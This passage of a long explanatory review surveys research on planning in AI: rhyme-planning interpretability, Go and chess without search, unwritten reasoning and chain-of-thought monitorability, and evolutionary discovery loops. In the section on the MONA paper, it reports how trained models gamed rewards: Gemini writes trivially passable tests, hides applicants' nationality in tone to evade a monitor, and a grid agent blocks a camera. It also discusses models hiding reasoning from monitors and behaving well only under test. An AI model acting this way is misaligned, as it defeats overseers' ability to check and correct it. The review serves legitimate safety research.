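Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, can choose a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. They gave it a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. At the line break, before the model wrote the next line, its activity already included patterns representing possible rhymes. The model normally ended the next line with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", it ended with "a powerful habit" instead. Such changes redirected the line only when made at the line break.

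*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning only if it chooses the last word early and that choice affects the words leading up to it. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* gives a very small example. Before some models write "accountant", they have an internal pattern that represents the word and causes them to write "an" instead of "a". If researchers remove the pattern, the models write something else.

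*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* finds that models writing rhyming couplets often identify a rhyme ahead of time, but that even large ones seldom plan far ahead. Planning seems to depend on model size. In a test described in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), researchers pushed models towards a different rhyme and checked whether the words before it changed too. Those words changed more than they would have by chance in models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but not in models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion.

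Other work found planning more widely. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and reports that they plan both rhymes and answers to questions. The researchers could change which rhyme or answer a model gave by altering its activity at an earlier point.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion. They tested models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But when Ma and Rui replaced the activity there, only Gemma-3-27B wrote a different rhyme. When they reached the rhyme, the other models drew on the end of the previous line and made almost no use of the information at the line break.

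These results may differ partly because the researchers interfered with the models in different ways. Pushing a model strongly towards a word may make it write towards that word even if it wouldn't normally choose one in advance. Ma and Rui's method instead swaps in activity that the model produced on another text, which is a better test of what it normally does. If this explains the difference, many of the 23 models may be able to plan a rhyme but not normally do it.

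### What looking inside can settle

Probes can miss plans. Bush and colleagues had to guess that a Sokoban plan would consist of directions for individual squares. If the network had stored its plans in some other form, the same probes might have found nothing. It would be much harder to guess what a plan for designing a lidar looks like inside a network. The plans researchers have found so far cover only a few chess moves, a small puzzle or a line of verse. A language model working on a project for weeks would probably keep much of its plan in written notes, and researchers would have to test whether it follows them.

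Matching results from a probe and an intervention can show that a particular system plans on particular tasks, but not that it has to plan to do them. Leela looks ahead in puzzles that a weaker version fails, which suggests that looking ahead helps. But Jenner and colleagues chose the puzzles because the weaker version fails them, and another network might solve them by recognising more patterns.

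Comparing systems can sometimes show that planning isn't necessary. Ma and Rui gave all their models the same kind of couplet, and only one relied on information about the rhyme at the line break. If the others rhyme equally well, the task doesn't require choosing the rhyme there.

But a writer can often finish a couplet without planning far ahead, because English usually offers several rhymes and the last few words can be steered towards one. The clearest signs of planning come from Sokoban and chess, where an early choice limits everything that follows. In Sokoban you can't take back a bad push, and in chess a sacrifice simply loses a piece if the follow-up doesn't work. Ready-made responses are also least useful when early choices matter this much.

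## Experiments that take away search or long horizons

A network may contain a plan it doesn't need, so researchers can take the planning away and measure how much ability the AI loses. They have done this by switching off the search programs that help game-playing networks, by stopping language models from writing out their reasoning, and by training AIs without letting them learn from distant results.

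### Go and chess without search

The board-game experiments are several years old, but they are still useful. Their search is a separate program, so researchers can remove it without changing the network.

DeepMind (2017) built AlphaGo Zero to learn Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search program tries out continuations, 1,600 times in the first training run, by following moves the network rates highly and having the network evaluate the position it reaches. It then chooses a move to play, favouring those it tried most often. This is explicit planning, done by ordinary code, because the program compares lines of play by their predicted results.

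Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero with and without its search in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They used the Elo scale, on which a player 200 points ahead wins about 75% of games. With search and five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185. The network alone, always playing the move it gave the highest probability, scored 3,055. At that gap, the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program.

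But 3,055 was still a high rating. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, was rated 3,144 with a search running on 176 graphics processors. Going by the ratings, AlphaGo Zero's network without search would beat AlphaGo Fan in about three games out of eight.

It could do this because training had stored the results of earlier searches. Training adjusted the network to reduce

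(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small term that stops the network's parameters from growing too large. Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the result the network predicted. For each move, π is roughly the share of the search's tries that went to that move, p is the probability the network gave it, and the sum is over all moves. Reducing the first part makes the network better at predicting winners, and reducing the second makes it better at predicting what its own search will choose.

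Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that the move leads to a good position and spends 70% of its tries on it. Training pushes the 10% towards 70%. In similar positions, the network will then suggest the move immediately, and the search can spend its time looking further ahead. After 29 million games, the network immediately recognised much of what earlier versions had needed a search to find. Newell described something similar in people, who search less as they become experts.

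Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a chess network that does no search of its own. They took the positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The network learned to predict these estimates, and it plays the legal move it scores highest.

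The network earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. Fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have solved them just by memorizing the answers.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs with and without search. The table also includes AlphaGo Zero's ratings, which are on a separate scale because they come from Go.

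| Program | Rating with search | Rating without search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 5,185 | 3,055 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,858 | 2,418 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 2,470 | 1,992 |
| Stockfish 16, and the network trained on its estimates | 2,711 | 2,299 |

In chess, the versions without search are 410 to 480 Elo points behind the versions with search, and would score only about six to nine points in a hundred games against them. The loss is smaller than in Go, but Leela and AlphaZero searched only 400 times per move in this tournament, so removing search took less away from them.

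### What is left when the search is gone

Ruoss and colleagues' network still does the simplest kind of planning, since it compares the legal moves by their predicted results. They tested whether this matters by training small networks to name a move directly. These solved 66% of puzzles, while networks that compared moves solved 83%. However, the networks that compared moves had trained on almost 30 times as much data, and further tests suggested that the extra data explained most of the difference.

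The network may also be doing something like search internally. At the same total size, networks with 16 layers solved 81% of puzzles and networks with two layers solved 55%. Ruoss and colleagues point out that more layers let a network do more steps of a calculation in sequence, as a search does, though going from 16 layers to 32 didn't help. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) describes a position in which the team's network finds Nigel Short's famous king march. This could be recognition rather than search, but Jenner and colleagues found that a Leela network does look several moves ahead internally. Taking away the search program therefore doesn't necessarily remove the planning.

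Ruoss and colleagues' network could find strong moves without a plan, but it needed help to stick to a sequence of them. This was clearest in games it was already winning. If one move forces checkmate in three and another forces it in five, the network scores both at about 100%. It has no record of which one it was following, so it can switch between them until the game is drawn, or even lost. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by bringing Stockfish back to choose among the network's five best moves when the network gave all five a winning chance above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this.

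*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much training it takes to replace search. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, and varied how much the networks searched during play. On a nine-by-nine board, ten times as much computing in training could replace about fifteen times as much in play, all the way down to a search of a single position. At that rate, replacing a search of 64 positions with a search of one takes about 34 times as much training.

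Whether the extra training saves compute overall depends on how often the program plays. If training takes compute T and all the searching you will ever do takes S, then ten times the training adds 9T and saves 14/15 of S, which lowers the total only if S is more than about ten times T. A program that will play millions of games can easily reach that threshold. For a project that people will do once, like inventing a particular sensor, searching when the problem comes up takes much less compute.

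Storage also takes more training as problems grow. In Hex, each extra row on the board multiplied the training needed for perfect play by seven, even with some search during play.

### Reasoning without writing it down

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each fragment of text it produces. If it writes out its reasoning before answering, it can build on what it has already written, so a longer text allows more steps. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and they read it to check for deception or dangerous plans. A model that can solve hard problems without a chain of thought must be doing the steps inside the network.

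Language models could do some of this years ago. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that wasn't built to play chess, solved 66.5% of the chess puzzles in Ruoss and colleagues' comparison.

Newer models can do much more. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, measured how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they control what their chain of thought reveals. Models reasoned better without a chain of thought when they had lower perplexity after pretraining, and with some changes to the network's design. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought. Wang and colleagues regard both measures as imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

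Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text, so lower is better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives OpenAI's own log-scale figures, measured on company code the models hadn't seen. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models began to consistently solve long-standing open problems in mathematics at around 0.76.

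draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathered more evidence that lower perplexity goes with better unwritten reasoning. This is a correlation, and a model that predicts text better tends to be better at most things, including reasoning in writing. But it fits what Jones found in Hex, where more training could replace work at the time of use.

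Language models seem to have the same trade-off. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, OpenAI has found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful one with a short chain. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing for each answer, which is expensive for a company that handles millions of requests. Companies therefore have a financial reason to move reasoning out of the text, whether or not they want to hide it.

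Another way to do this is to send the network's internal activity through the same layers many times before it produces any text. Researchers call this a looped transformer, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly one. draganover argues that looping increases unwritten reasoning further. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, is more cautious about whether looping has anything to do with hidden chains of thought.

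Liu (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, found that small looped networks could reach correct intermediate deductions and then overwrite them in later loops, sometimes undoing a finished solution. Liu added a connection that learns which earlier results to keep. With it, a network of only 7 million parameters solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, and it was still improving after more than 20,000 steps. The network solved only 13.6% of ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from examples, with two tries at each. This suggests that a network can solve hard problems through long calculation, without writing out its reasoning, when the rules are known, but the method helped this network much less when it had to find the rule.

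A model that writes nothing may still plan explicitly inside its network. The partial deductions in Liu's Sudoku network are at least something such planning could use. People may also be able to read such states. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes two ways to inspect models trained to keep their reasoning steps as internal states, which are to train probes on the states or to translate the states back into words. Researchers can test such methods by slipping a hint into the question and checking whether the method reveals that the model relied on it.

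An agent's actions also stay visible. An AI on the lidar project might silently decide to test a wider filter, but it would still have to book the test chamber, write the test code and pass its results to the next call. Engineers would see these actions, but not necessarily which alternatives the AI had rejected or whether it had considered any.

This makes experiments on written reasoning hard to interpret. A model that succeeds without writing may still be planning internally, and one that fails may only have lacked room for intermediate steps. Most people can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, for example, even though long multiplication doesn't require weighing up plans. These experiments measure how many steps a model can do without writing them down, and planning is only one use for those steps.

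### Training without long horizons

Stepwise supervision still lets the AI think ahead but removes distant results from its training. In *MONA*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind define a precise version of this method, also called MONA, and test it in three environments.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an AI so that each action aims for the largest total reward from that point on:

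r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ is the reward for the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If an early action makes a later reward easier to get, training strengthens the early action too. MONA replaces the whole sum with

r₁ + A

where A is the overseer's approval, meaning an estimate of how much this action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, made without seeing what the action led to.

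MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI takes several steps that together earn a high reward in a way its developers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues proved that under MONA an AI has no incentive to influence any state or reward after the current step. It still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a bad idea sound good.

In one of the environments, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solves programming problems. It first writes ten tests for its solution, and another copy of the model checks that the tests are correct but not that they cover the problem. It then writes the code, and its reward depends on how many of its own tests the code passes. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer. For example, if the problem is to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides, the model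 could use only triangles with two equal sides in its tests, and a program that always answers yes would pass them all. The model's rewards rose while its code did badly on proper tests that it never saw. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better code.

In another environment, the same model reviews loan applications. It first rewrites the application without the applicant's nationality, then decides using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, while cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time.

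The ordinarily trained model scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, but the monitor found almost nothing because the model had learned to hide the information in its tone. Two of the rewritten applications describe teachers with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, identical except that one is Welsh and the other English. The Welsh version describes the ratio of debt to income as very low, while the English one warns of very little disposable income. When the researchers swapped the nationalities in the applications, the model's decisions got much worse, which showed that it was using them. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and the swap didn't affect its decisions.

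Nobody gave the model the subgoal of passing on the nationality, and it did so despite a monitor designed to prevent this. This is good evidence that training on later results can produce an unwanted subgoal. It doesn't show that the model planned it, since training would have strengthened a biased tone even if the tone began by chance. The monitor's penalty also had little to do with the model's use of tone, because the model still hid the information there in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality.

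Rewarding each step is not enough to prevent this hacking. The ordinarily trained models received the same rewards for their first steps as the MONA models, but they learned to hack because the second step's reward could also affect how training adjusted the first. The hacking also came back when the researchers based approval of the rewritten application on the decision that an unchanging copy of the model made from it. Showing overseers how things turned out, in order to improve their judgement, could therefore bring the hacking back.

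The remaining environment is a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The program earns one point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per move. The game is supposed to end when the camera detects the first box falling in. But the program can block the camera with one box, then push both into the hole. This raises its score as long as the second box takes fewer than 100 extra moves. Programs that optimised over many moves learned to block the camera, and the one trained with MONA did not.

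### Whether MONA costs ability

Byrnes expects training of this kind to leave an AI unable to do important work. Farquhar and colleagues agree that it may hurt performance. An agent trained with MONA will, almost by definition, earn less reward than one trained the ordinary way, and they think it would be difficult, if not impossible, for it to find AlphaGo's move 37. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose mistakes people can still usually catch and fix.

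They also proved two results in MONA's favour. If the overseer's approval is perfect, MONA finds the best possible strategy. If the approval reflects what an expert would achieve from each position, the AI will do at least as well as the expert, because it can pick the action that leaves the expert best placed to finish. An AI that imitated the expert could at most match them. Both results assume that training works perfectly and that the approval is accurate. Byrnes doubts that the approval would be accurate for the question about the bolts.

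The experiments with Gemini can't settle how much honest ability a model loses under MONA, because Farquhar and colleagues designed both tasks so that looking further ahead helped mainly with cheating. In the programming task, they also told the model to write bad solutions at the start so that training had something to improve, which they think subtly affected what it learned.

The grid is more informative because Farquhar and colleagues could add random errors to the overseer's approval. With accurate approval, a program that optimised one step at a time did the task properly. As the errors grew, programs needed to optimise over more steps to do it well, which is a small-scale version of the loss that critics predict. But even with large errors, programs with a middle range of horizons did the task without blocking the camera. Developers might be able to find a similar range for larger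 tasks, although Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which looking two steps ahead leads to a much worse result than looking one step ahead.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried an auction game in which two AIs could make more money by taking turns to win at very low prices. They expected ordinary training to teach the AIs to do this and MONA to prevent it. The ordinarily trained AIs did experiment with hints and coded bids, but they went back to competing, and the AIs trained with MONA competed too. The researchers call the result inconclusive and suspect their training setup was the problem. Longer horizons don't always produce long-term schemes, at least with a model of this ability and fairly short training.

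MONA also shortens the horizon only in training. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the trained model may still act on a longer horizon, and it might keep any long-term planning it learned from human writing.

### From games to research projects

The board games have fixed rules, so a program can work out exactly what a move does and who has won. This is why AlphaGo Zero could play 29 million games and store what it learned. It found corner sequences that were new to professional players, but it was using search when it found them. Ruoss and colleagues say that training a network on another program's estimates requires a strong program, and that the network is unlikely to do much better than that program. Research has no equivalent of Stockfish to estimate how promising each experiment is. A network can make a discovery without planning only if the discovery is close enough to what earlier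 searches found, or if something else does the searching.

A Go program also never has to invent a new kind of move, whereas the engineers designing a lidar might have to invent a new remedy for the drifting laser if the known ones are all too expensive.

MONA's tasks are small in a different way. The two that use language models have only two steps each, and a person could check either step in a few minutes. A research project may have thousands of steps, and an overseer may be unable to tell which of them are useful. To measure how much MONA reduces performance on such projects, researchers would have to train two copies of a capable research agent, one with MONA and one on long-term results. They would need projects where looking ahead helps with honest work as well as with cheating, and they would have to judge the finished research by a standard that neither copy had been able to influence.

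## Inventions made without a planner

The board-game networks could do without search partly because they had learned from an earlier search. Biological evolution produced eyes and wings without any planner to learn from. Since 2023, fairly simple loops built around language models have also made new discoveries in mathematics. Evolution and these loops are the best counterexamples to the claim that invention requires explicit planning. How much we can learn from them about research depends on where each process got its goal, its new variants and its test for choosing among them.

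### Evolution

In evolution, variants come from mutation and, in many species, from the shuffling of genes in sexual reproduction. The test is whether an organism leaves descendants, and nobody sets a goal.

Evolution makes up for its lack of planning with an enormous number of trials. Richard Lenski's laboratory has kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* growing since 1988, in a broth with a little glucose and more citrate, which this species normally can't eat when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability to eat the citrate after about 31,500 generations. Each population adds roughly 500 million cells a day, so the twelve had produced nearly 30 trillion cells by then.

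Evolution also struggles to reach designs whose early stages are useless. Any particular letter of *E. coli*'s DNA changes in roughly one copy in ten billion, so each single change would have occurred about 3,000 times among the 30 trillion cells the experiment had produced. A design that needs two particular changes at once would turn up about once in 10^20 cells, more than three million times the experiment's total. Evolution gets there sooner only if the first change survives for some other reason, as the earlier mutations that made citrate-eating possible seem to have done. Evolution can't select a harmful change for its later benefits, whereas a chess player can give up a knight to force checkmate.

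Natural selection cannot start a design over. In a giraffe, a nerve from the brain to the larynx runs down the neck, loops round an artery near the heart and comes back up, a detour of several metres. No small change would move the nerve to the other side of the artery, and every ancestor had to be able to survive and reproduce.

Evolution shows that obstacles can be overcome without explicit planning, but it gives less reason to expect that a laboratory could do without such planning.

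### Improving a wheel without understanding it

People may need less understanding to develop technology than it seems. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues published an experiment in which students in Lille tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions. Participants worked in chains of five and had five trials each. Everyone after the first in each chain saw their predecessor's last two settings and the resulting speeds.

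Across 14 chains, the average speed on a participant's last trial rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first person to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel did about 154, so the chains made more than 70% of the possible improvement. To test understanding, the researchers showed each participant ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair was faster. The average score was 4.60 for the first person and 4.47 for the fifth.

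In another 14 chains, participants could also pass on a written theory, which made no noticeable difference to speed. A wheel's speed depends on how close its weights are to the hub and where its centre of mass lies, but only 6 of the 56 people who inherited a theory got one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a correct theory about only one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, and they tried a narrower range of wheels.

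François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon were writing an article that argued the opposite when they noticed a problem with the test. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that participants could answer "no difference", which was always wrong. Someone who expected the three answers to come up equally often would have gotten about a third of the questions wrong by choosing it. The Lyon group rebuilt the wheel, wrote two 24-question tests without that option, and added a control group who never used the wheel. This time understanding rose along with speed. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) then challenged the wider theory that technology evolved mostly through blind copying.

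A third group, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), ran the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 participants. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, they found that participants' scores on the ten pairs were unrelated to the speed of their wheels. But the written theories improved over the first four people in a chain, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. They concluded that the original test was flawed because it asked participants to compare wheels, when they had practised building them.

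So the claim that understanding stayed flat is in some doubt, but even if it's right, it doesn't show that the participants did without planning. The researchers gave them a goal, and they chose each new setting because they expected it to be faster, which is means-end reasoning with a poor world model. They probably weren't guessing blindly, since a chain got most of the way to the top speed in 25 trials, with 12^4, or 20,736, possible settings. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* reports a similar point from an outside researcher, who noted that the students avoided settings that would obviously slow the wheel.

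The wheel also existed before anyone took part in the experiment. Högberg and colleagues point out that an experiment can't test for invention if it gives participants no chance to invent. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, a study in which people made baskets, suggests that predicting causes and effects probably matters when someone plans and builds a basket for the first time. Improving a design may take much less understanding than coming up with it.

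### Rewarding whatever is new

A test can also mislead a search. The computer scientists Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that most ambitious objectives don't reveal the steps that lead to them. Scoring candidates by how close they come to the objective may therefore discard the ones that would have led to it.

In one experiment, an evolutionary program made random changes to the small neural networks that controlled simulated robots in a maze. One version of the program favoured robots that finished nearest the exit. But the maze had dead ends close to the exit, and robots that went into them scored well and got no further.

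The other version, novelty search, ignored the exit and favoured robots that finished somewhere new. It scored each robot x by

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours, taken from the current robots and an archive of earlier unusual ones, and "dist" measures how different two behaviours are. In the maze, that was the squared distance between the places where two robots finished. Once several robots have reached a dead end, another one there earns almost nothing, so the search moves on.

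On the harder of two mazes, novelty search found a robot that reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs, after testing about 35,000 robots on average. Rewarding closeness to the exit worked in 3 runs, and choosing robots at random worked in 4. Nobody had to work out which intermediate positions a successful robot would pass through, as a planner might when setting subgoals.

Novelty search still depended on people. A program checked whether any robot had reached the exit, and the researchers had chosen to define a robot's behaviour as the place where it finished, which works well for a maze. When they removed two of the outer walls, robots could wander off and finish somewhere new every time. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 runs out of 100, and rewarding closeness to the exit succeeded in 2. A lidar project has the same problem, because there are endless new ways to build a sensor that doesn't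 work.

### A predictor with no goals

AlphaFold, a DeepMind system, predicts a protein's folded shape from the sequence of its building blocks. DeepMind trained it to match shapes that laboratories had already measured, and it has no preference about what people do with its predictions. In a 2020 competition on proteins whose shapes weren't yet public, many of its predictions were about as accurate as experiments. Two of its developers shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

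The designers of Scientist AI hope to repeat this kind of success more widely. But AlphaFold had unusual help. Biologists had stated the problem precisely decades before, and had since collected well over 100,000 protein structures for it to learn from. AlphaFold also invents nothing by itself, and contributes to invention mainly by replacing a slow test with a fast one. Measuring a protein's shape can take months, but a designer who wants a certain shape can now predict the shapes of thousands of candidates and make only the most promising.

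### FunSearch

In FunSearch, a language model supplies the variants and an ordinary program tests them. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used it on the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). The problem is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each of n dimensions, without any three lying in a line, where lines may wrap round the edges. In eight dimensions, there are around 3^1,600 possibilities.

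The researchers wrote a short program that builds a set by repeatedly adding the allowed point with the highest priority, and a scorer that counts the points. The language model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. The first version gave every point the same priority. At each step, FunSearch showed the model two earlier functions, sorted by score, and the model wrote a third. FunSearch discarded functions that crashed, ran too long or produced invalid sets, and stored the rest with their scores.

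FunSearch also kept several separate populations, called islands, so one early success wouldn't take over the search. It periodically emptied the worst half of them and restarted each from a good function on a surviving island.

After about a million attempts, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. The model was not trained on the problem and did not choose which functions were kept, and the researchers found that the choice of model made little difference. The model may plan a little within each function, but nothing in the system planned the sequence of functions. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that new mathematics requires a planner.

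People did some of the thinking. On a related problem, FunSearch itself raised a bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program that did this, saw that it treated groups of coordinates symmetrically, and used that symmetry to raise the bound considerably further.

### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor at Google DeepMind, which can rewrite whole files of code. One of its targets was multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications for two four-by-four matrices, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Any such method corresponds to a way of splitting a certain three-dimensional block of numbers into simple pieces, with one multiplication for each piece. The researchers supplied a standard program that searches for ways to split the block, and a scorer that reports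 the fewest pieces the program finds.

In each cycle, a controller program picks one version of the search program to improve and a few others as inspiration. It puts them into a prompt with instructions and their scores. A Gemini model replies with edits to the code. The controller applies the edits and runs the new version, first on small tests to drop bad versions early. Then it stores the result in a database for later cycles to use. Many cycles run at once.

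AlphaEvolve found better methods for multiplying matrices through edits that built up over 15 steps. One method multiplies four-by-four complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years. AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 other mathematical problems, matching the best known answer on about 75% of them and beating it on about 20%. Google has used AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs to machines across its data centres, where it recovers 0.7% of computing capacity on average. Another AlphaEvolve program cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

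AlphaEvolve involves more planning than FunSearch. In one example, the model explains that an image classification network has only three blocks, that adding more should help it learn complex features, and that another change should prevent overfitting. It justifies each edit by predicting what the edit will achieve, so it reasons from ends to means, one edit at a time. AlphaEvolve needed thousands of attempts where FunSearch needed millions. That fits the idea that planning saves trials, although AlphaEvolve also used larger models and gave them more feedback. Novikov and colleagues found that results got clearly worse when they used only a small model, or when they removed the evolutionary loop and kept showing the model the initial program.

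The evolved matrix program also penalized values far from whole or half numbers, an intermediate aim that the original program lacked. The idea came partly from people, who had asked for nearly whole numbers in the prompt. This subgoal is about as harmless as one can be, because it sits in code that anyone can read and ends when the program stops.

### What the successors have shown

Several groups have built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. EvoX, one of the newest, dates from March 2026 and changes its own search strategy during a run. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* describes a product whose users must supply working code and their own measures of success. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to a kind of encryption that lets computers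 work on data without decrypting it.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines how such systems make progress, using 121 recorded runs of four systems, including EvoX, on 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same line of descent. The most common edit was adjusting a number. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score.

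Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and used a standard tuning method to adjust only the numbers, with 24 tries each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, this matched or beat the best score from the whole run. Much of the later "evolution" was therefore tuning, not invention. The chain from the starting program to the best one was also short, typically six steps in mathematics and four in programming. Some runs, like AlphaEvolve's on matrices, build longer chains, but they are still far from a project in which thousands of decisions depend on one another.

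On the programming problems, the researchers rescored the winning programs on private tests that the systems hadn't seen. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning their public scores improved while their private scores got worse. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 despite a better public score.

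### When a loop can replace a planner

| Case | Source of the goal | Source of variants | Test | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* and citrate | None | Random mutation | Survival and reproduction | Nearly 30 trillion cells |
| Novelty search, harder maze | Researchers, who checked for the exit | Random changes to networks | Difference from earlier behaviour | About 35,000 robots |
| FunSearch | Researchers | Small language model | Scoring program | About a million programs |
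| AlphaEvolve | Users | Stronger language models | Scoring program | Thousands of programs |
| Wheel chains | Researchers | People | Timed run | 25 per chain |

The problems differ too much for a strict comparison, but processes generally needed fewer tries when their variants came from a better-informed source. That matters when each try takes a lot of time or resources. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate because it can spread the work over many machines. But if a lidar prototype takes a week to build and test, one workshop would need almost a century to try 5,000 of them.

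Simulation can make a physical invention easy to test. In 2006 NASA launched satellites with an antenna that an evolutionary program had designed by testing candidates in simulation. The method worked because engineers can calculate accurately how an antenna will behave. Nobody has counted how many technologies can be tested accurately by computer. Algorithms, circuits and many mechanical parts can, at least in part, but most drugs can't, because no simulator can yet replace a trial in patients. Novikov and colleagues say that tasks requiring manual experiments are outside AlphaEvolve's scope.

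In every case but evolution, somebody also had to turn a vague goal into something a program or a stopwatch could measure. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would steer it towards valid solutions. Most of AlphaEvolve's new mathematical results were on problems that Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao had suggested, and they also advised on how to state them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which they wrote with two colleagues, says the user typically provides the scorer. People did much of the planning for these inventions before the loop started.

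Some alignment research would suit a loop like this. Suppose you want a program that reads an AI's code and flags sabotage. You can plant sabotage in a thousand files, count how many the program catches, and let the loop improve the program overnight. But the score is only a proxy for how well the program would catch sabotage that an AI was trying to hide. The loop keeps any change that raises the score, including tricks that work only on the planted examples, even if no part of it has a hidden goal.

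Pelleriti and colleagues could spot overfitting because the programming contests had private tests. Alignment researchers can hold back tests too, but they can't repeatedly run the case they care about most, a capable AI with a real opportunity to do harm. An AI that behaves well only while being tested would also score the same as one that always does.

Other parts of the field have nothing to score yet. Wentworth imagined an AI finding that no system could satisfy the definition of corrigibility, and the difficulty was deciding what should replace that definition. A loop could search for systems that meet a new definition, but someone would have to write it first.

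## How AI agents made discoveries in 2025 and 2026

With AlphaEvolve (2025), people state the problem and an ordinary program decides which attempts to keep. In 2026, developers gave whole problems to groups of AI agents and let them decide much more. To judge how much planning the models did in a given case, it helps to ask who chose the problem, who divided up the work, who decided what to do after a dead end, and how anyone knew the answer was right.

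### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem is whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on it.

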